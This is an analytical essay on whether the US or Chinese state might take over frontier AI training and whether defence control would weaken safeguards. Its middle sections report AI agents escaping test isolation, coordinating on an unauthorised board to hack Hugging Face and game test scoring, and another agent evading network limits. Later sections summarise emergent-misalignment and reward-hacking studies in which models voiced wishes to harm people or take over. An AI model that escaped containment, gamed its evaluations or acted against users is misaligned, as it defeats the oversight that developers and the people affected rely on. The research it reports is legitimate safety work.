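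Genesis relies on existing frontier models, which researchers choose through a gateway and use without a separate purchase (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). The models it trains itself are for science. President Trump's order of November 2025 calls for scientific foundation models trained on federal data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, and one project on Lux makes custom models for problems such as the structure of 3D-printed alloys. Gil complained that people talk about Genesis as if it were only about AI, when "it's AI for something" (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

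Genesis does have a defence side. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, is responsible for classified AI development and, in Jamison's words, "advanced model capabilities". One of the mission's official challenges is to design weapons systems faster. NVIDIA (2025) describes Solstice's purpose broadly, as AI for security, science and energy. A frontier training run would fit that description, although no official has announced one.

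In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was developing alternatives to Claude, and some outlets took this to mean that it was building its own large language models (LLMs). The Mainstream's *Pentagon moves to replace Anthropic AI with new in-house and partner models* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, saying that it was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments". He said that engineering work had begun and that the models would be ready for use "very soon".

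"Government-owned" describes where the models would run, and Stanley didn't say who would train them. "Very soon" is also a much more plausible timetable for installing finished models than for training new ones. Two days after the Bloomberg report, *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (Curry, 2026) named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the replacements under consideration, and the department did turn to commercial suppliers. Stanley's statement is therefore poor evidence that the department is training a model from scratch, though it could still have a separate project to do so.

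Two other bodies have advisory or coordinating roles and would not train a model themselves. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, which could recommend a training project but couldn't carry one out. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force that coordinates federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

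The task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities (The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). Officials described to the Wall Street Journal an approach in which industry would lead in managing risks. The report could still, in principle, call for a national project. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and Hegseth is a member. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* adds that the task force could continue past its deadline or hand its work to a government agency. If that agency received a large budget for chips, it would be worth watching much more closely than the task force.

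### Whether a large project could stay secret

A project on the scale Berg and Ho describe would be almost impossible to hide. It would need most of the NVIDIA computing power they expected the whole country to have, so other customers would notice that their chips hadn't arrived. The budget would also be hard to hide, because even at the Manhattan Project rate it would exceed the published total for all US intelligence spending, which has been roughly $100 billion a year. And a site that used more electricity than New York City would need gas turbines, new power lines and a lot of concrete, all of which grid planners, suppliers and satellites can see.

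The government could make the training run less conspicuous by dividing it among several smaller sites, each of which would look more like an ordinary data centre. Berg and Ho assumed a single site because that is the hardest case for the power supply. The total number of chips would be the same, though, so anyone who followed NVIDIA's sales could still see the orders.

Researchers would leave traces too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he guessed correctly that their authors were working on a bomb. Missing papers would reveal less now, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. But if fifty well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months and none of them announced a new employer, their former colleagues would talk about it. Hiding the programme from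 a rival state would be harder still if Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated the laboratories those researchers would come from.

A run the size of the Solstice calculation would be much easier to hide. A 150-megawatt data centre no longer stands out, and the government could rent one through a contractor or use a machine it had openly bought for something else. Outsiders could see the building and estimate how many chips it held, but they couldn't tell from its electricity use whether the chips were simulating a warhead or training a language model.

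A secret takeover of a company's computers would be even harder to spot in satellite images, because the chips, buildings and power lines would stay where they were. Observers would have to look for changes in the company's behaviour, such as tighter usage limits for customers, a model that missed its release date, or staff who stopped speaking at conferences. Each of these also happens for ordinary reasons. Outsiders knew why Anthropic had paused its training that summer mainly because the company told them.

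## China: state direction, private laboratories and the army

Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon, and it won one of its two cases. Chinese companies have far less protection against government demands. If states tend to take over frontier AI once they have the means, we should expect China to do so first.

Chinese models are not quite at the frontier. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China commission that had called for an American Manhattan Project for AI, describes China as innovating close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. That is close enough for China to serve as a test case for state direction of frontier AI, since a government that wanted to direct the country's most advanced training would start with the developers already doing it.

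### Who trains and funds the leading models

Private companies develop most of China's frontier AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes Doubao. Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax began as start-ups.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government are developing China's most capable models. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and have analysed thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents. They argue for limits on chip sales to China, and an army laboratory training frontier models would have strengthened their case, so the fact that they didn't report one is some evidence that none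 exists.

The state usually invests alongside private investors. The venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led Moonshot's $2 billion funding round in May 2026, and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile also invested, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot hopes to do the same early in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*.

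DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In its first round, worth about $7.4 billion, investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. The exception was the state's AI investment fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Those rights alone don't give the fund control of the company. Liang put in roughly $3 billion himself and told investors that he cared more about basic research and AGI than about short-term profit. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, some of it from powerful state-backed institutions (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Company records now list China Mobile and China Telecom as investors alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds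 Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

The state spends so much partly because foreign investors pulled back. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. The state has since committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, much as it once did for solar panels and electric cars. Local governments invest too. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) describes one deal worth hundreds of millions of yuan.

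### Chips, passports and data

Beijing's strongest control over AI training comes from limiting which chips companies can use. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said in 2026 that China had broadly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". McFaul and Bresnick also mention recent official guidance meant to limit the laboratories' use of foreign chips.

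This has probably affected at least one major training run. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for its next model. Training kept failing for technical reasons, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model was late. Officials who influence the choice of chips also influence how large the next model is and when it is ready. This is the closest they are known to have come to driving frontier development in China, and it slowed that development down. They may think the delay was worth it. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, and the two companies have since worked together on programming tools for those chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026).

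The state also controls whether leading researchers can travel. China has long restricted foreign trips by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. By May 2026 it had begun requiring some founders, executives and researchers at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September officials extended the rule to some executives' spouses and children, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. New regulations that month also allowed exit bans on people judged a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). When Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing made Meta undo the $2 billion deal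 and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

Aschenbrenner thought an American project would need similar security measures. China has imposed some of them without setting up such a project. Preventing engineers from leaving the country doesn't determine what they train, although it makes them easier to recruit if the state wants to.

InternetUA reported that in September China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the leaders of the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of covertly sending American users' data to the Communist Party. If they are right, DeepSeek is a source of intelligence for the state, but that does not mean the state decides what DeepSeek trains.

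### Military-civil fusion and the contract record

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to let the army draw on civilian technology and to make the state arms companies compete with outsiders. Because of it, foreign officials often treat every Chinese technology company as a branch of the army. Its predecessor dates from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. Chinese officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals seem unchanged.

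The best public evidence on how this works for AI comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used more language models to extract the winners, bids and prices, and checked a sample by hand. (CSET had earlier studied nearly 350 equipment contracts from 2020.) In all, 1,560 organisations won contracts. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's, and sorted these by how they described their own ownership.

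Of the 338, 243 reported no state ownership. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies' contracts were worth more in total, at $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for the research institutions. The average state-company contract was about $750,000, more than four times the average for either of the other groups. The state electronics conglomerate CETC won 90 contracts, while iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

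Military-civil fusion has brought many new suppliers into the army's AI work without displacing the old ones. The number of notices also rose by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues put the rise at 16 per cent, which doesn't match their own counts.

The sums are tiny by the standards of frontier AI. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. DeepSeek raised almost 14 times that total in its first funding round. Much of the money also went on things unrelated to large models, because the study's definition of AI includes drones, logistics systems and virtual reality. One typical contract was for a drone simulator. Classified contracts are missing, so the true total must be higher, perhaps much higher, but nothing in the published sample looks like an order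 to train a frontier model.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, found that the army's requests before it awards contracts include decision-support systems, better sensors and software that combines data from many sources. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many of the projects have short deadlines, and the army seems to be experimenting with what is available instead of waiting for a breakthrough.

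### How the army gets its language models

The best-known early example is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer operational questions. Meta called this use unauthorised, but it had published the weights and couldn't take them back.

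Meta trained its early models of that size on at most two trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took no more than 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of Berg and Ho's estimate for GPT-4. ChatBIT therefore added little to a small model that an American company had paid to train.

The army has since turned to Chinese models. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen army tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen. In May 2026 the army sought a wider range, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. It wanted to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection. The army may want several suppliers for the same reason as the Pentagon.

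Units have asked for DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths and control groups of uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted it for a cyber training system capable of "intelligent attack". Most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools go to private firms, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. State companies lead in the CSET study, but these jobs suit firms that can install a new model quickly, while the large state contractors also sell drones and command systems.

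Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so another firm can install the model for the army without DeepSeek's permission. The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic over what Claude could be used for, but a Chinese unit needs no such agreement with DeepSeek, which may never learn how its model was used. The army also has less influence over the next model than a paying customer would, because it has no payments to withhold from the developer.

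The army's public requests for computing are also modest. McFaul and Bresnick found a military laboratory that sought 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in May 2025 for research with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Running for 100 days at 35 per cent of their top speed, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, or roughly a four-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4. That is ample for adapting an existing model but far too little to build a frontier one. Military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). This technique, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of a better model's abilities with relatively little computing, but someone else has to train the better model first.

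The most ambitious proposal on record may be a December 2024 patent application described by Recorded Future (2025). In it, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on open sources and secret intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from spies. The model's purpose would be close to that of Israel's Unit 8200. The application doesn't show that anyone built the model.

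According to the Jamestown Foundation, some experts at the Chinese army's artillery academy complained that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are the same size, so either the complaint was garbled in translation or some of the army's experts don't know these models very well. On the public evidence, the Chinese army follows the commercial laboratories, and does so more cheaply than the Pentagon.

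### A national project or industry first

People who think Beijing is organising for a national project point out that the state has a vote in DeepSeek, decides which chips companies may buy and can keep researchers in the country. The House committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and they did not say what the visitors discussed.

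China also has the money for a project. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts Chinese AI investment of $139 billion in 2026, which is only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level but more than the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho used as the budget for an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Beijing could fund a project that size without raising new money if it pooled the country's AI spending. It would get less computing power per dollar if it had to use weaker chips, and companies would lose the machines that serve their customers.

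The other reading is that Beijing mainly wants AI to spread through factories, offices and public services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for more than 70 per cent take-up of AI agents and devices by 2027. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and developers have made over 100,000 variants of Qwen, Luong found. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. It would be odd for Beijing to allow this if it saw its best models as secret weapons. The funding also looks more like industrial policy. Wang cites a figure of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed within two years. A state trying to build one great laboratory would probably not have encouraged so many small ones.

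For now, there is stronger evidence that Beijing wants to spread AI through industry than that it wants a national project. Beijing and the companies are already doing much of what spreading AI would involve, while the evidence for a national project mostly shows what Beijing could do. The two aims are compatible for a while, because a government can encourage everyone to use AI and still keep its researchers and chips available in case it later decides on a national project.

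Open sources can't rule out a secret project. Purchasing notices show what a unit wanted, but often not whether it got it or whether it worked. The most sensitive purchases don't appear at all. Published military research can also be unreliable. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* discusses an article on AI's uses and risks by staff of China's top military body, and notes that its publication could be deliberate signalling or misdirection. Much of what outsiders know about the travel rules comes from unnamed sources, and several of the most detailed reports on the army come from Americans who want tighter restrictions on China.

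A Chinese project would also be easier to hide than an American one, because China has no opposition party to examine the budget and its press can't report freely. The project would still have to get its chips from somewhere, and China is short of them. If a leading laboratory stopped publishing its weights, that would be weak evidence of a project, because the laboratory might just want to charge for them. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all handed their chips over to the same site, that would be much harder to explain commercially.

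## Whether safeguards would be weaker under defence control

If the US or Chinese government took charge of frontier training, the argument that this could lead to catastrophe would still depend on safeguards being weaker than they would otherwise have been. A defence project could have weaker safeguards than a careful, closely regulated company but stronger ones than today's companies, so the choice of comparison matters a lot.

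People who have compared private and national AI projects disagree about which would be safer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge ranks a project shared between the US and its allies as safest and a national American project second. He puts a private American project last because companies race for customers and don't bear all the harm from the risks they take. Barnett and Scher saw no difference between a national project and lightly regulated companies in the danger of losing control. These are informed guesses, and nobody has measured any of this.

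### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, and that were supposed to be isolated, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

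OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. In September, an agent got past network restrictions during another training run. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. So a company will sometimes stop without a government order, even when stopping is expensive, but these pauses came after something had gone wrong.

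Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause development. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025 that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

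This is not a high standard for a defence project to meet. Its main strength is that much of it is public. OpenAI and two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks.

### How defence control might weaken safeguards

Secrecy is probably the biggest difference. If agents in a classified programme had attacked Hugging Face, the company could still have reported the break-in, but outside investigators would have needed security clearances to learn how it happened, and they might not have been allowed to publish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages such secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. Companies keep secrets too, but they have customers, and their former employees talk. A classified project could hire testers with clearances and might even show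 them more than companies show METR, so it would be more likely to lose public criticism than testing.

Hidden progress could also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm advances beyond what is safe, both firms risk a common disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slower pace is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, presumably because a firm that cheats gets a head start before its rival notices. Two secret state programmes could hide their progress for years, much longer than companies that release a model every few months.

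Defence programmes and companies differ less on deadlines, since companies also rush to release products. But officials may believe that missing a deadline could lose them a war, whereas a company would lose money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Some people in the industry already tolerate a similar level of risk, going by the extinction estimates that Ackerman cites.

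Defence users also want models that refuse less, because some commercial models refuse questions that are legitimate under military doctrine (*ARMOR 2025*, 2026). Whether removing these refusals weakens a safeguard depends on who is using the model. A company refuses to discuss certain weapons partly because it can't check the intentions of millions of strangers, whereas the Pentagon vets its staff. But a refusal can also stop a rogue insider or an officer with an unlawful order, and vetting is less help against them.

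A defence project would also escape some civilian rules. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and American states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. The United States has few such rules to escape, though. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier development was President Biden's executive order, which ended in January 2025. A government project would also gain some overseers that companies don't have. An inspector general, for example, reports to Congress and can demand an agency's records, although Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the existing offices have enough technical expertise.

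### A race between two teams

The pressure to beat a rival could weaken safeguards in a company or a ministry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability *1 − s* and otherwise works.

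A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions when µ is small.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If they choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. Now one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it, the difference between its own success and its rival's. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/2. It will keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost:

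*se*/µ = 1/2, so *s* = µ/(2*e*)

If µ and *e* are both 1, the teams choose a safety level of one half, and half the races end in disaster. Both would be better off taking full precautions, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disasters. But if both did, either team could improve its own prospects by being slightly less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

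| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, but extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that can be careful and still win. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

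A government takeover would reduce the number of teams but might increase the enmity between them, because rival states may hate losing to each other more than rival companies do. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1. The risk would fall from 60 to 50 per cent if nobody knew anyone's capability, and stay at about 67 per cent if everyone did. If the companies' enmity had been only 0.25, the takeover would raise the risk from 20 to 50 per cent in the first case and from 45 to 67 per cent in the second. Nobody knows the real values, so we can't use the model to determine whether a takeover would be safer, but it does show that the risk depends on more than the number of competitors.

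Later research has supported the claims about rivalry more than the claim about ignorance. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises a related finding that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little experimental evidence linking falling behind to unsafe choices, but its main results come from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race.

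### What fine-tuning can do to a model

A defence project might also damage a model's safety training by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained code with security flaws but no warning to the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A copy they trained on secure code didn't do this. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

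The rate depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the well-known 20 per cent figure came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting answers. On the team's 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained copies of each open model on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code, then asked them to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model's secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship", while its insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun. Another AI model scored the answers. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters,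 and larger models were generally more affected. This isn't very reassuring about frontier models, which tend to be large.

Stopping training earlier can sometimes prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found seven cases among the open models in which training on insecure code caused misalignment. In five of them, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice also became misaligned, but stopping earlier would not have prevented this in any of them while keeping 90 per cent of the learning.

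Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce refusals could accidentally produce a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They didn't test this, and the warning goes well beyond their data. Their models learned to give people dangerous code or advice, but training a model on logistics or the law of war doesn't teach it to act against its user. The context of the training examples also seems to matter. In one of Betley's control experiments, the examples showed users asking for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

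*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became more misaligned, but much less so if their instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable. Training them beforehand on documents written to teach the same idea did not protect them, even though they seemed to believe it. A defence project therefore couldn't treat a model's stated approval of military work as proof that its training had been harmless.

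The effect may also be concentrated in questions similar to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a question's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's internal representations, predicted how badly a model would behave on it. The average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73. If military models behave the same way, they would misbehave mainly on questions about targeting or deceiving an enemy, and ordinary chatbot tests might miss it.

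A company that fine-tunes a model to hack computers runs a similar risk, so the risk isn't specific to defence. Defence control would matter more for efforts to reduce it. Someone has to test the model at several points during training and be willing to stop early, even if the model could still learn more. This is harder if the test questions are secret, few people can see the results and a commander has set a tight deadline.

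### The case for one state project

Supporters of a state project can first argue that it would improve security. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which no company had reached level three in 2024. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a leading foreign intelligence service. A government could impose the vetting and physical protection that Aschenbrenner wants, and disconnect the computers from the internet. Better security would also protect the other safeguards, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training. Proper isolation might also have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, though it would be very inconvenient for developers who want to train agents to use the internet.

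A single project would end racing between American companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A single order could also stop all American frontier training. OpenAI's pauses didn't oblige any other company to pause, but a state project could set one danger threshold for all such training. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage, because nobody would have to worry that the least careful developer would benefit.

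Bureaucracy might also help by slowing development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the AI is less capable than the most capable AI its developer knows how to handle. A slower project gives safety researchers more time at each level of capability. The benefit would be smaller if China continued at full speed, since officials would then be under pressure to catch up.

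Forethought, a research organisation, examines most of these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and is not convinced. It points out that teams inside one project can still race each other, and that regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when companies look for faults in each other's models or publish safety research to seem more responsible.

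Pooling American chips could either reduce or increase the pressure to race China. It might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could later use to slow down. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would be easier to guard, but it would attract more serious attacks, and a very large one could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones.

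Forethought calls the overall question very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, and it doesn't think centralising would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. So it isn't really claiming that a state project would have weaker safeguards against losing control. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and says it hasn't modelled how that risk trades off against concentrated power. One commenter replied that the whole conclusion depends on that low estimate. Someone who thought the chance was 50 per cent would care much more about being able to stop.

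Another commenter compared each new project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are disastrous AIs. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster from five projects would be about 23 per cent. Real projects aren't independent, because they use similar methods and hire from the same small group of people. If one method fails for everybody, four extra projects add much less danger than this calculation implies, though each still adds another chance for someone to be careless.

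Other readers doubted that a central project would be well run. One thought the president might appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. Another thought that centralisation would greatly slow progress, as it had in nuclear fusion, where most government money went to a single reactor design for decades. A third replied that fusion had been waiting for better materials. The objection about appointments seems more serious to me, because the power to stop everything is a safeguard only if the person who holds it is willing to use it.

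### Two secret programmes

The Manhattan Project is a partly encouraging example, because a wartime military programme examined the worst possible accident before its first test, in July 1945. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Other physicists on the project, including Hans Bethe, checked this and concluded that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it.

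But only a few people could check the calculation, and nobody outside the project could object to the risk. Belfield notes that the project hid much of its funding from the Cabinet, the vice-president and Congress. The United States had already exploded several atomic bombs by the time Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

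Experts in a secret programme can also miscalculate. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had well-tested physics to work with, but AI developers have no comparable equations for predicting whether a new model will follow their instructions.

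The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much worse example. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter without recording it in the main logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. A civilian factory could make the same mistake.

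Secrecy made the outbreak worse. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and local doctors had to treat patients without knowing where the disease had come from. The government had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so telling the truth would have exposed an illegal programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

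Civilian laboratories have fatal accidents too. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory there. The British government set up an inquiry, and doctors knew which disease they were treating. Sverdlovsk was a secret site in a dictatorship, so we should expect less extreme failures from the Pentagon. The case is more relevant to a Chinese project, or to any project whose managers would be breaking the law if they reported an accident.

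### Protections for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven protections for a centralised American project, without saying whether such a project would be a good idea. The most practical is a way for junior staff to stop a training run, much as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. A technician who saw a sign of danger would contact a designated senior person, who would order the halt. The senior person would not interact with the model, in case it had become good at manipulating people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt.

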